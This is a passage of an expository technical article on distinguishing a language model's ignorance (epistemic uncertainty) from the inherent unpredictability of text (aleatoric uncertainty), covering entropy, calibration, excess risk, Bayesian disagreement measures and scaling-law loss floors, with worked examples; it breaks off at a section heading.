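# Separating a language model's ignorance from the unpredictability of text by comparing models of different scale

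## What a language model's uncertainty about the next word contains

A language model is a program, trained on a very large body of human writing, that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. The model is uncertain when it spreads the probability over several continuations. This can happen because human writing allows many continuations at that point, or because a fact determines the continuation and the model has not learned it.

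*Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference between a model's ignorance and the unpredictability of text with two sentences about Sweden. The first, "Vänern is the largest lake in the country of __", has only one correct ending, so if a model writes "Finland" after giving it a probability of 5%, the low probability is good reason to suspect a fabrication. The second, "Sweden has beautiful __", has many good endings, so a model that gives "lakes" a probability of 5% and writes it has made no mistake. The other 95% may be spread over words like "landscapes", "cities" and "people", none of which contradicts the claim that Sweden's lakes are beautiful.

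Statisticians call uncertainty epistemic when it comes from missing knowledge and aleatoric when it is inherent in what is being predicted. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives a fair coin as an example of aleatoric uncertainty, since no further training data or context would improve on a forecast of 50%. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates epistemic uncertainty with a model trained mostly on English that has to handle a language with little written material, where more text in that language would help.

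Whether uncertainty about the next word is aleatoric or epistemic depends on the context the predictor sees. Nobody can complete "My birthday is in __" from those four words alone, but a reader can if the writer's biography is on the previous page. For a given context, aleatoric uncertainty is the part that no predictor could remove, and epistemic uncertainty is the part that a better predictor would remove.

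### Entropy, cross-entropy and divergence

Language models work with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For example, a model may receive "DEEPSEEK" as the four tokens D, EEP, SEE and K (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*). For each context, the model outputs a next-token distribution q, which assigns a probability q(t) ≥ 0 to every token t in its vocabulary, with Σ q(t) = 1. In a made-up example from Ahdritz and colleagues, a model reads "Vänern is the largest lake in __" and gives Sweden 0.4, Norway 0.4 and Europe 0.2.

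Entropy measures how spread out such a list is:

H(q) = −Σ q(t) log₂ q(t)

Entropy is measured in bits. A certain outcome has 0 bits, a fair coin has 1, and eight equally likely tokens have 3. The lake distribution has an entropy of 1.52 bits. The formula uses only the probabilities, so a model that assigns 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 to "landscapes", "cities" and "lakes" after "Sweden has beautiful __" has the same entropy. Computing this number, called the predictive entropy, requires only the model's output.

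Whether the uncertainty is warranted depends on a second list, the true distribution p: the probabilities with which each token really follows that context in human text. Cross-entropy is the model's average loss when the tokens come from p and the model predicts q:

H(p, q) = −Σ p(t) log₂ q(t)

If every writer continues the lake sentence with "Sweden", the loss is −log₂ 0.4, or 1.32 bits. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far q lies from p:

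D(p‖q) = Σ p(t) log₂ (p(t) / q(t))

It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. A line of algebra connects the three quantities:

H(p, q) = H(p) + D(p‖q)

The loss is the entropy of the true distribution plus the divergence from it. H(p) is the aleatoric part, which even a perfect predictor would pay. The divergence is the epistemic part, the share of the loss that a model could still avoid, as Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbabilityBench*, describe it. (The general name for such avoidable loss is excess risk.)

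The table shows this calculation for three contexts. The model's probabilities are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 in each, and the true distributions are invented. All values are in bits.

| Context | True distribution | Predictive entropy | Loss | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vänern is the largest lake in __ | Sweden 1 | 1.52 | 1.32 | 0 | 1.32 |
| Sweden has beautiful __ | landscapes 0.4, cities 0.4, lakes 0.2 | 1.52 | 1.52 | 1.52 | 0 |
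| A context with two equally common endings, each at 0.4 in the model | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.52 | 1.32 | 1.00 | 0.32 |

Predictive entropy is the same in every row, so it can't distinguish the model's ignorance from the unpredictability of the text. The loss can't either. It is 1.32 bits for both the lake sentence and the context with two endings, but all of it is avoidable for the lake sentence and only about a quarter is avoidable for the other context. Real tokens can also combine ignorance and unpredictability in this way.

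### Why training favours honest uncertainty

During training, the model reads real text, outputs q, and then receives the token that came next. Its loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave that token, which is 4.32 bits if the probability was 5% and 0.15 bits if it was 90%. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower this loss across billions of contexts. The average loss approximates the cross-entropy. Since H(p) does not depend on the model, training can reduce only the divergence.

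Under this rule, a model achieves the lowest average loss only by predicting the true probabilities. Statisticians call such a loss strictly proper. Suppose one word follows a context 70% of the time and another word 30%. A model that predicts 70/30 has an average loss of 0.88 bits, compared with 1.10 bits for predicting 90/10 and 1 bit for predicting 50/50. A well-trained model should therefore be more confident where text is more predictable.

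A language model is trained to predict what people write, which is not always true. Kalai and colleagues note that large training corpora contain many factual errors and that models reproduce them. If a tenth of writers give a certain wrong date, a perfect predictor gives that date a probability of 10%. It has no epistemic uncertainty in the sense used here, but it will still sometimes output the wrong date.

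### Calibration

A model is calibrated when outcomes occur at the rates it predicts:

P(outcome | the model gives it probability c) = c

If a model is calibrated, answer A is right in about 30% of the multiple-choice questions on which the model gives A a probability of 30%. Kalai and colleagues use the older example of a weather forecaster. It should rain on about 30% of the days for which the forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain.

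Cross-entropy training tends to produce calibrated models. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain why with the example of a model that is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them. The model could lower its loss by giving its top answer slightly less probability whenever it is 70% confident. Training should already have made such a simple improvement. Kalai and colleagues make the argument exact for one threshold. They take all the outputs to which a model gives more than a certain probability, multiply those probabilities by a common factor, and renormalise. The rate at which the loss changes with that factor equals the size of the model's miscalibration at the threshold. If the miscalibration is not zero, some rescaling lowers the loss, so training has not yet reached a minimum.

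The argument covers base models, which are trained only to predict text. Chat models are trained further, often by reinforcement learning, for goals other than low cross-entropy. Nakkiran and colleagues tested models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions, grouping answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably calibrated. Instruction-tuned models were not, and neither were base models that wrote out their reasoning first. A chatbot's probabilities are thus weaker evidence about its uncertainty than those of its base model.

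Even perfect calibration does not separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Ahdritz and colleagues point out that a model can be perfectly calibrated on balanced multiple-choice questions by giving every option equal probability every time, although its confidence then carries no information. With two options, the entropy is 1 bit per question. All of that bit is ignorance if each question has a definite answer, but none of it is if a coin flip decides the answer. Calibration constrains only averages over many cases, so any single prediction can still be far from the truth.

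Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, call a model entropy-calibrated if the entropy of the text it generates equals its loss on human text. When a model's average entropy at the next token matches its average loss, that entropy is the sum of the aleatoric and epistemic parts, but the total doesn't show how large each part is. Cao and colleagues found that the match fails in long generated passages, where base models' entropy per token rises further above the loss as the passage grows because the models' small errors accumulate.

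### Total uncertainty as a warning of fabrication

Researchers want to separate a model's ignorance from the unpredictability of text largely because of hallucination, the tendency of language models to state plausible falsehoods confidently. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a 600-billion-parameter model, for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn. When a model spreads probability over many dates and only one is correct, its uncertainty is epistemic, and a date sampled from that distribution will usually be wrong.

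Ahdritz and colleagues describe showing users the probability of each word and highlighting the low ones as a band-aid. A threshold that flags "Finland" at 5% also flags "lakes" at 5%, along with many other harmless word choices. A threshold low enough to avoid flagging those misses fabrications. *Kernel Token Contradiction* (2026) describes the aleatoric part of the uncertainty as desirable because it keeps a model's writing creative, so suppressing it would also be unwise.

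Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, measured how much less reliable uncertainty scores become when a question has several right answers. They wrote 539 questions in matched versions, one with a single right answer and another that accepted any of several, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." Five models answered the questions. The researchers used sixteen uncertainty scores to rank the answers from most to least trustworthy, then graded each ranking on a scale where 1 is ideal and 0 is random. Ranking by the average entropy of the tokens in an answer earned a grade of 0.593 on the questions with one right answer and 0.405 on those with several. The grades for all sixteen scores fell. In the simplest case, if N answers are equally good and the model knows them all, each gets probability 1/N, and the uncertainty of any one of them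 is log N. With eight good answers that is 3 bits, even though the model has no gap in its knowledge.

A grade of 0.405 is still well above chance, so total uncertainty remains a useful but diluted signal. The questions were short and factual. The dilution would probably be worse in free prose, where nearly every sentence could have been worded differently, but the experiment did not test that.

The same researchers made a third version of each question by removing the detail that identified its subject. The models mostly picked one reading and answered it confidently, so their uncertainty was too low. This kind of ambiguity fits neither of the two labels well, because a predictor that has only the question can't reduce it, but asking what the question was about would resolve it.

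### The distribution that nobody observes

If we knew p, we could subtract H(p) from the loss to get the epistemic part. But text supplies only one continuation per context. When an article contains the sentence "Sweden has beautiful lakes", we have no record of what a thousand other writers would have put after the same preceding paragraphs. A model that gave "lakes" a probability of 5% incurs a loss of 4.32 bits, the same as if it had given "Sweden" 5% in the sentence about Vänern, and we can't tell from a single observed token which loss was avoidable.

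Collecting more text does little to reduce the share of it made up of words that occur only once, because word frequencies are heavy-tailed, with a few very common words and an enormous number of rare ones. Cao and colleagues work with an idealised model in which the word of rank i has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α. In a sample of m words, this share then shrinks in proportion to m^(1/α − 1). They measured α at about 1.11 for a collection of stories, which gives an exponent of −0.10, so ten times as much text cuts the share by only about a fifth. This estimate is for single words. Contexts of several hundred tokens hardly ever recur, apart from famous quotations and boilerplate.

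Many facts also appear only rarely in training text, and this rarity directly causes ignorance. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for arbitrary facts that follow no pattern, a calibrated base model's rate of false statements should be at least about the share of facts that appear once in training. If 20% of birthdays appear once, we would expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Because such facts are rare, researchers also lack the repeated observations that would reveal the model's ignorance.

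Researchers can build simulations in which p is known. Dai and colleagues wrote simulators for peer review, credit risk and covert data transfer, hid some of the factors that decide each outcome, and turned the visible ones into short memos. For one memo about a submitted paper, the probability of acceptance is exactly 0.860, so the error in a model's forecast can be calculated directly. Nobody has such a simulator for human writing in general.

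For natural text, researchers have looked for indirect evidence. Some train models of increasing size and extrapolate their falling losses to a floor to estimate the entropy of text. Others use a larger model as a stand-in for the true distribution and look for places where it is confident and a smaller one is not. They can use labels from such pairs to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the smaller model's internal activations what the larger model would do. Prompting experiments need no larger model. The experimenter places a candidate answer in the context and measures how readily the model copies it. Other researchers collect several independent answers to the same question, which provides the repetition that ordinary text lacks. Others train several models and treat disagreement among their predictions as a sign of ignorance.

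## Theory: defining ignorance as avoidable prediction loss

To separate a model's ignorance from the rest of its uncertainty, we need a standard for what a predictor could have known. *DEUP* (Lahlou, Jain and colleagues, 2021) uses the best possible predictor as that standard and measures how much worse a given model does. This definition applies to any prediction task and any loss, so it covers predicting temperatures as well as the next token of a text.

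### Point-wise risk, the Bayes predictor and excess risk

Let x be an input, such as the text so far, and let Y be the outcome that follows it. A predictor f makes a prediction f(x), and a loss ℓ(Y, f(x)) grades that prediction against the outcome. The point-wise risk is the average loss at this one input:

R(f, x) = E[ℓ(Y, f(x)) | X = x]

The Bayes predictor f* has the lowest possible point-wise risk at every input. Its risk, A(x) = R(f*, x), usually stays above zero where the same input can lead to different outcomes, and Lahlou and colleagues use it as their measure of aleatoric uncertainty. For epistemic uncertainty they use the excess risk, which is the gap between a predictor's risk and the Bayes predictor's:

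ER(f, x) = R(f, x) − A(x)

Suppose a forecaster predicts tomorrow's temperature, and the loss is the square of the error. After a certain weather map, the temperature averages 15 degrees, with a standard deviation of 2. The Bayes predictor forecasts 15 and has an average loss of 2² = 4. Someone who forecasts 18 has an average loss of 4 + 3² = 13, so the excess risk is 9. Studying more days with similar maps could remove this excess, but the average loss would still be 4.

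Excess risk has two sources. A model of a given size and architecture can compute only certain functions. Call the best of these, judged by average risk over all inputs, h*, and call the model that training actually produces h. Then:

ER(h, x) = [R(h*, x) − R(f*, x)] + [R(h, x) − R(h*, x)]

Lahlou and colleagues call the gap between h* and the Bayes predictor "model uncertainty". It comes from the limits of the model class, so a better model class shrinks it. They call the gap between h and h* "approximation uncertainty". It comes from finite data and finite computation during training, and more data shrinks it. This gap can be negative at a single input, because h* is best only on average. Developers usually increase model size and training data together, so the difference in loss between a small model and a large one combines changes in both uncertainties.

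The Bayes predictor is the best of all functions, with no limit on computation. If writers correctly look up the digit that completes "The ten-billionth decimal digit of π is __", the answer is certain and the irreducible loss is zero. A model that gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1 has an excess risk of 3.32 bits, and a model ten times larger would probably have the same. So "ignorance" in this sense includes answers that a model can't work out, as well as facts it has never read.

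### The log-loss case, step by step

For a language model, the point-wise risk is the cross-entropy between the true distribution p and the model's next-token distribution q. Adding and subtracting Σ p(t) log₂ p(t) splits it into the entropy of the truth and the divergence:

−Σ p(t) log₂ q(t) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t) + Σ p(t) log₂ (p(t) / q(t))

expected loss = H(p) + D(p‖q)

Only the divergence depends on the model, so the Bayes predictor is whatever q makes it smallest. To find that q, we can use the fact that ln z ≤ z − 1 for every positive z, with equality only at z = 1. Put z = q(t)/p(t), multiply by p(t), and sum over the tokens that can really occur:

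Σ p(t) ln(q(t) / p(t)) ≤ Σ (q(t) − p(t)) ≤ 1 − 1 = 0

The left side is the negative of the divergence, in natural-log units. The divergence is therefore never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p at every token. So the Bayes predictor outputs the true distribution and has risk H(p), and any other model's excess risk is D(p‖q).

*Predictive Uncertainty Quantification via Risk Decompositions for Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Kotelevskii and Panov, 2024) shows that the same split exists for every strictly proper loss. Each such loss corresponds to a convex function G of the probabilities. The irreducible part is −G(p), and the excess risk is the height of G at p above the tangent plane to G at q, known as a Bregman divergence. Setting G to negative entropy gives the log-loss result. For the Brier score, another common way to grade probability forecasts, the excess risk is the squared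 distance between p and q.

The choice of loss matters most for confident mistakes. If the correct answer is Sweden and a model gives Norway a probability of 0.99 and Sweden 0.01, the excess risk is 6.64 bits under log loss and 1.96 under the Brier score. Lowering Sweden's probability to 0.0001 doubles the excess risk under log loss to 13.29 bits, but raises it only to 2.00 under the Brier score. Log loss is the natural choice for language models because training minimises it, but a few very confident errors can dominate the average.

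### Three predictions compared

The table applies the formula to two models' predictions for the lake sentence, "Vänern is the largest lake in __", and to a context in which four words are equally common and the model gives each a probability of 0.25. All values are in bits.

| True distribution | Model's prediction | Predictive entropy | Irreducible part | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden 1 | Sweden 0.4, Norway 0.4, Europe 0.2 | 1.52 | 0 | 1.32 |
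| Four words, 0.25 each | The same four words, 0.25 each | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Sweden 1 | Norway 0.99, Sweden 0.01 | 0.08 | 0 | 6.64 |

When only Sweden is correct, the excess risk is −log₂ of the model's probability for Sweden. With the four equally common words, every ratio p(t)/q(t) is 1 and every logarithm is 0, so the excess risk is 0.

Ranking the three predictions by entropy exactly reverses their ranking by excess risk. The harmless prediction has the highest entropy, and the one that puts almost all its probability on Norway has the lowest, at 0.08 bits. Predictive entropy is the loss a model would have if its own distribution were the true one. For the confident but wrong Norway prediction, it is about an eightieth of the actual loss.

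How often such errors occur depends on calibration. Suppose a calibrated model assigns probability 0.99 to one answer and 0.01 to another in each of a hundred contexts, and each context has a single correct answer. The more likely answer is correct in about ninety-nine contexts, where the loss is 0.0145 bits, and wrong in one, where the loss is 6.64 bits. The average loss is (99 × 0.0145 + 6.64) / 100 = 0.081 bits, which equals the entropy of the model's prediction. The entropy is therefore an accurate estimate of the ignorance averaged over the hundred contexts, although it is far too low in the one where the more likely answer is wrong.

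### Predictive entropy in a calibrated model

The agreement in the hundred contexts is an example of a general result that Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) derive for next-token prediction in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*. They assume full calibration, meaning that among all the contexts for which the model outputs a given distribution q, the next tokens occur with exactly the frequencies in q.

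Sort the contexts into groups by the model's output. In a group with output q, the tokens follow q, so the average loss is −Σ q(t) log₂ q(t), which is H(q). Averaging over all the groups gives the mean predictive entropy:

average loss = E[H(q)]

The average loss is also the average irreducible part plus the average divergence. Write H(Y|X) for the average entropy of the next token Y once we know the context X. Setting the two expressions for the loss equal gives:

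E[H(q)] = H(Y|X) + I(Y; X | q)

The last term, a conditional mutual information, is the number of bits about the next token that the context contains and the prediction lacks. It equals the uncertainty about Y given only the model's prediction q, minus the uncertainty given the context X too. The first quantity is E[H(q)] for a calibrated model. The second is H(Y|X), because the model computes q from X, so knowing both is the same as knowing X. For a calibrated model, this missing information equals the average excess risk.

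If the model isn't calibrated, the loss has a third part. Let c(q) be the distribution that tokens really follow when the model outputs q. Then:

average loss = H(Y|X) + I(Y; X | q) + E[D(c(q)‖q)]

The added term is calibration error. Replacing each output q with c(q) removes it without using the context. It still counts as excess risk, but is a fault in how the model quantifies its uncertainty. The missing information is harder to recover because that requires extracting more from the context.

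Ravanbakhsh and colleagues credit the result to Bröcker's work on weather forecasts in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008). Bröcker split a forecaster's average score into the overall uncertainty of the weather, a penalty for miscalibration, and a reward for resolution, which is how much the actual frequency of rain varies from one forecast to another. He notes that always forecasting the long-run frequency of rain is calibrated but not very informative.

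A calibrated forecast can leave out useful information. In an invented example, it rains on 30% of days, and one forecaster gives a 30% chance every day. Her predictive entropy and average loss are both 0.88 bits. A second forecaster can distinguish two equally common kinds of day, one with rain 10% of the time and the other 50%, and forecasts accordingly. Her average loss is 0.73 bits. Both are perfectly calibrated, but at least 0.15 bits of the first forecaster's uncertainty was avoidable. For text, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues give the example of a predictor that always assigns each token its overall frequency in the language. It is also fully calibrated, although it uses no information from the context.

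### Are real models calibrated?

Researchers can hardly check full calibration directly, because a model almost never predicts exactly the same distribution over tens of thousands of tokens twice. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested it indirectly. They froze each model, fitted a correction to its predictions on some texts, and measured the loss on others. The correction adjusted each prediction using only the prediction itself, not the text. If the correction lowers the loss, the original model's calibration error is at least as large as the improvement.

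The simplest correction was a single temperature, which sharpens or flattens every prediction. A more flexible one gave each token its own scale and offset, and a third used a small neural network. On the study's own character-level models, which predict one of 256 byte values and have roughly 0.8 to 170 million parameters, the network recovered between 0.02% and 0.68% of the estimated reducible loss. A second test covered 45 public models from the Pythia, DataDecide, Qwen and Delphi families, with up to 72 billion parameters, on 96 web texts from an August 2026 crawl. No correction recovered as much as 0.34% of the total loss. In the Pythia and Qwen models, confidence in the top token differed from its accuracy by an average of 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points.

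These errors are small, but the test can only put a lower limit on miscalibration. A more flexible correction might reduce the loss further, especially by adjusting the probabilities of the many unlikely tokens in a large vocabulary. The 0.34% is also a share of the total loss, part of which no model can remove, so the same improvement is a larger share of the reducible loss. Still, the results rule out a gross miscalibration that a temperature or a small network could repair. It seems reasonable to treat mean predictive entropy as a close estimate of the loss for base models on ordinary web prose.

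*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) tested Llama 2 on questions asked in several wordings. Varying the wording did little to improve the base model's calibration, which suggests that the model was already well calibrated on each single wording. The chat version, which Meta had trained further on human feedback, was more sensitive to the wording.

Several other recent experiments support the finding by Nakkiran and colleagues that post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, damages calibration. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five base models and their instruction-tuned versions on 22,267 factual questions, measuring confidence in an answer as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. After instruction tuning, the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 1.8 to 26.2 percentage points for LLaMA-3.1-8B. Wrong answers with a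 confidence of at least 0.95 became 10 to 35 times as common across the five pairs, rising from 50 to 1,768 for Qwen3-8B. Accuracy also fell by 8 to 11 points.

Part of the increase came from the chat format. When Huang and colleagues gave three tuned models the same bare prompts as their base versions, confident errors were still 4 to 14 times as common as in the base models. The exact multiples are uncertain because the Qwen3-8B base model made 50 such errors in one experiment and 92 in the other. Also, a geometric mean of token probabilities is not the probability that an answer is right. But neither problem could plausibly explain a gap that grows from 2 points to 26.

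The effect of post-training on calibration depends on the method. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compared methods on Qwen3-4B. Supervised fine-tuning, which minimises the same log loss as pre-training but on example answers, produced well-calibrated confidence. Calibration got worse with reinforcement learning and with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. This fits the theory, because neither of these two methods rewards a model for matching the frequencies of outcomes. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that instruction tuning and human feedback can hurt calibration even when they improve accuracy. It attributes part of the damage to the conversational format, because tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

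Nakkiran and colleagues also explain why even base models can lose their calibration when they write out their reasoning first. Training can correct a model's confidence in an answer only if the model can easily predict, before it writes anything, how likely it is to give that answer. A model can probably do this before naming a capital city, but often can't before working through an arithmetic problem, because the answer depends on steps it has not yet taken.

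The identity for calibrated models therefore applies to base models that predict text. A chat model's entropy need not match its loss on any body of text, and after reinforcement learning it's unclear which text its probabilities should match.

### Two models with identical outputs

Suppose one model completes "The referee tossed a coin and it came up __" in invented stories, where writers choose heads and tails equally often. It gives each a probability of 0.5. Another model completes the same sentence in articles about real finals. Half of the tosses came up heads, and every article reports the recorded result for its final. This model hasn't learned which tosses came up heads, so it also gives each side 0.5.

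| | Invented tosses | Recorded tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Average loss | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Calibrated | yes | yes |
| Irreducible part, H(Y\|X) | 1 bit | 0 |
| Missing information, I(Y; X \| q) | 0 | 1 bit |

Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help distinguish the two settings. In both, the record shows a 50/50 prediction every time, followed by heads half the time and tails half the time, so any score or statistical test calculated from it gives the same result for both models. Intermediate cases produce the same record too. For example, if half of the contexts led to heads 90% of the time and the other half led to tails 90% of the time, a model that couldn't tell them apart would still predict 50/50. Of its 1-bit average loss, 0.47 bits would be irreducible and 0.53 bits avoidable.

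To separate the cases, we need something beyond the outputs and one outcome per context. We could use a better predictor. One that had learned the results of the finals would have zero loss on the recorded tosses, while no predictor could get below 1 bit on the invented ones. We could also use two independent continuations of the same context, since they would always agree about a real final but only half the time in fiction. The argument covers only the models' outputs, so their internal activations might still differ.

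### Irreducible for whom?

Someone who measured a coin's motion precisely could predict the toss better than chance, even though a coin toss is the standard example of irreducible uncertainty. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues use this example in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) to argue that the line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty has a clear meaning only within a particular model of the situation. They propose calling uncertainty epistemic if some available experiment would reduce it. For a language model, the experiment might be asking the user a question or looking something up.

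If this is right, then "irreducible" seems to be a fact about what we happened to give the predictor and not about the text. The reply is to accept the dependence and state it. H(p) is irreducible relative to a context x and a population of text, and once we have fixed both, it no longer depends on the model. Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, turn the dependence on context into a formula. Let z be what the user really meant by an incomplete prompt x, and let p_z be the true distribution of answers once z is known. Under log loss:

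expected loss = E[H(p_z)] + E[D(p_z‖p)] + D(p‖q)

The first two terms add up to H(p). The average entropy E[H(p_z)] would remain after a clarification. A clarification would remove the average divergence E[D(p_z‖p)], which Vashurin and colleagues call specification uncertainty. D(p‖q) is the excess risk, as before.

Their example is the prompt "Who won the race?" Suppose half of the people who type it mean a race that Ann won, and the other half mean one that Bea won. Given only the prompt, the true distribution is 50/50 and the irreducible part is 1 bit. This bit disappears if the user says which race they mean. If the model gives Ann a probability of 0.9 and Bea 0.1, its excess risk is another 0.74 bits, which a better model would remove without needing clarification. If the race hadn't been run yet, some uncertainty would remain even with a better model and a specified race. The ambiguity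 in the stripped-down questions of Goloburda and colleagues counts as specification uncertainty, as does the ambiguity about which race the user means.

Much of the disagreement about labels comes from leaving the context unstated, as in three papers that discuss the same two quantities. In 2024, Hou and colleagues proposed a method that generates clarifications of a prompt. They called the uncertainty that clarification removes aleatoric and the uncertainty that remains epistemic. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues object to the first label because one can't call uncertainty irreducible and then reduce it by asking the user. Vashurin and colleagues object to the second because the remaining uncertainty can persist even if the model is perfect.

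Separating the three terms has some practical value. Vashurin and colleagues used a small Gemma model to estimate them for questions that were either complete or deliberately damaged. Specification uncertainty was higher for a damaged question than for an intact one 78% of the time, compared with 54% for the uncertainty that remains after clarification and 52% for epistemic uncertainty. On a set of naturally ambiguous questions, the figure for specification uncertainty was only 66%, but total uncertainty was close to guessing at 52%.

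How predictable a word is depends on the population of text as much as on the context. After "The driver got out of the __", British writers may put "lorry" where American writers put "truck". If the population is all English text, the choice between them is partly aleatoric. If it is British newspapers, the choice is almost always "lorry", and a model trained on mixed text has some excess risk on them even if it has learned both usages perfectly. Calibration also depends on the population, and Nakkiran and colleagues stress that their definition is always relative to a chosen distribution of questions.

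The true distribution may not be meaningful for inputs far outside the population. Kotelevskii and Panov give the example of a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs that is then shown a picture of a pigeon. The correct probability of "cat" has no clear value, so neither does the excess risk. Strange prompts raise the same problem for language models. If nobody would ever write a sequence of words, there is no frequency with which people continue it.

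A comparison between models must give both the same context, because a model that can also search the web may remove uncertainty that is irreducible for the other. It must also use text from a population that both could have learned.

### Bayesian substitutes for the missing truth

An analyst can estimate excess risk without observing p by using uncertainty about the model's parameters. A Bayesian analysis represents this uncertainty as a posterior, a distribution over the parameter settings that are compatible with the training data. Each setting makes a prediction, and the analyst treats each prediction in turn as if it were p.

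Futami, Iwata and colleagues (2022), in *Excess risk analysis for epistemic uncertainty with application to variational inference*, explain why a substitute is needed: calculating the real excess risk requires both the true distribution and the Bayes risk, and an input by itself reveals neither. They define a Bayesian excess risk in which the outcomes come from the model's own posterior. Under log loss this equals a familiar measure of disagreement:

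entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions

If half of the plausible settings give heads a probability of 1 and the other half give it a probability of 0, the average prediction is 50/50 and the measure is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If every setting predicts 50/50, the measure is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. The measure can therefore distinguish a recorded toss from an invented one, provided the plausible settings give different predictions for the recorded one.

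Futami and colleagues prove that, for squared loss and a model class that contains the correct regression function, the variance of the predictions cannot exceed the average excess risk of the individual settings, and that both shrink as the training set grows. Kotelevskii and Panov examine how many measures the approach allows. In the formula for excess risk, an analyst can replace the truth, and separately the model's prediction, with either the individual predictions or their average, which makes four combinations.

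The choice between them has a large effect. Suppose one plausible setting gives heads a probability of 0.9, another gives it 0.1, and the two settings are equally likely. Using the individual predictions as the truth and the average as the model's prediction gives the disagreement measure above, which is 0.53 bits here. Swapping the two roles gives 0.74 bits, and using individual predictions for both gives 1.27 bits. Using the average for both always gives zero. The analyst cannot tell from the posterior which of these is closest to the real excess risk.

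All of them also depend on the model class. If every setting makes the same mistake, the settings agree and the estimate is near zero, however large the error. Lahlou and colleagues demonstrate this with a Gaussian process, a method that fits a curve and draws error bars around it. They fitted it to points at the two ends of an interval, and in the gap between them the true curve ran well outside the error bars. With five more points, a second fit had error bars of almost zero width everywhere, so a researcher relying on it would have had no reason to investigate the region where the first fit had failed.

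Ravanbakhsh and colleagues likewise point out that disagreement among language models of one size can't reveal what all models of that size get wrong. Lahlou and colleagues therefore train a second model to predict the first one's loss directly, which also captures shared errors. But the predicted loss still includes the irreducible part, so without a separate estimate of that part to subtract, it is only an upper limit on the model's ignorance.

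## Loss curves: how much of the entropy of text no model can remove

One way to estimate the irreducible part of a language model's loss is to train models of many sizes, measure how their loss falls, and calculate where the fall would end. The usual formula for the curve is:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens in its training data. The other five letters are constants that researchers fit to the measured losses. As models grow, A/N^α shrinks, and as training data grows, B/D^β shrinks. If both could grow without limit, only E, the loss floor, would remain.

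*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) equates the floor, E, with the loss of the Bayes predictor, which is the entropy of the true distribution. If models approach that distribution as their size and training data grow, their divergence from it falls to zero, leaving only the entropy in the loss. E is then the average aleatoric uncertainty, and the other two terms are the average epistemic uncertainty. Those two terms correspond roughly to the two sources of excess risk that Lahlou and colleagues distinguish, since A/N^α comes from limited model size and B/D^β from limited data.

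### From guessing letters to fitting curves

In 1951, Claude Shannon estimated the entropy of English by asking people to guess the next letter of a passage. People guess predictable text more easily, so their success rate sets bounds on the entropy. Shannon thought the uncertainty stopped falling once a reader had seen about 100 letters, at between 0.6 and 1.0 bits per letter. In 1990, Hilberg reinterpreted the same data and argued that the uncertainty falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of preceding letters (Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy, 2026, *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*). In that case, four times as much context would halve the uncertainty, which would approach zero as the context grew.

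Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls smoothly with scale. In their fit, ten times as much computing power cut the loss by about 11%. A curve of that form approaches zero, but they noted that the trend must level off because natural language has some entropy. They conjectured that the loss at the point where two of their fitted trends contradict each other is a rough estimate of the entropy per token.

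In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), Henighan and colleagues added a floor to the formula and fitted it separately for each kind of data, including images and video. They interpreted the floor as the entropy of the data and the rest of the loss as the KL divergence, "under plausible assumptions" about what happens with unlimited data and computation.

In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens each. The formula they fitted, with separate terms for model size and amount of data, became the standard one. They also trained a larger model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter.

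*Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the fitting as a computer search for the five constants that bring the logarithm of the predicted loss closest to the logarithm of the measured loss across all training runs. The search uses a Huber penalty, which counts large misses less heavily than squaring them would, so a few failed runs can't dominate the fit. A search can get stuck on a poor answer, so the researchers start it from 4,500 combinations of constants and keep the best result.

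### Two fits to the same training runs

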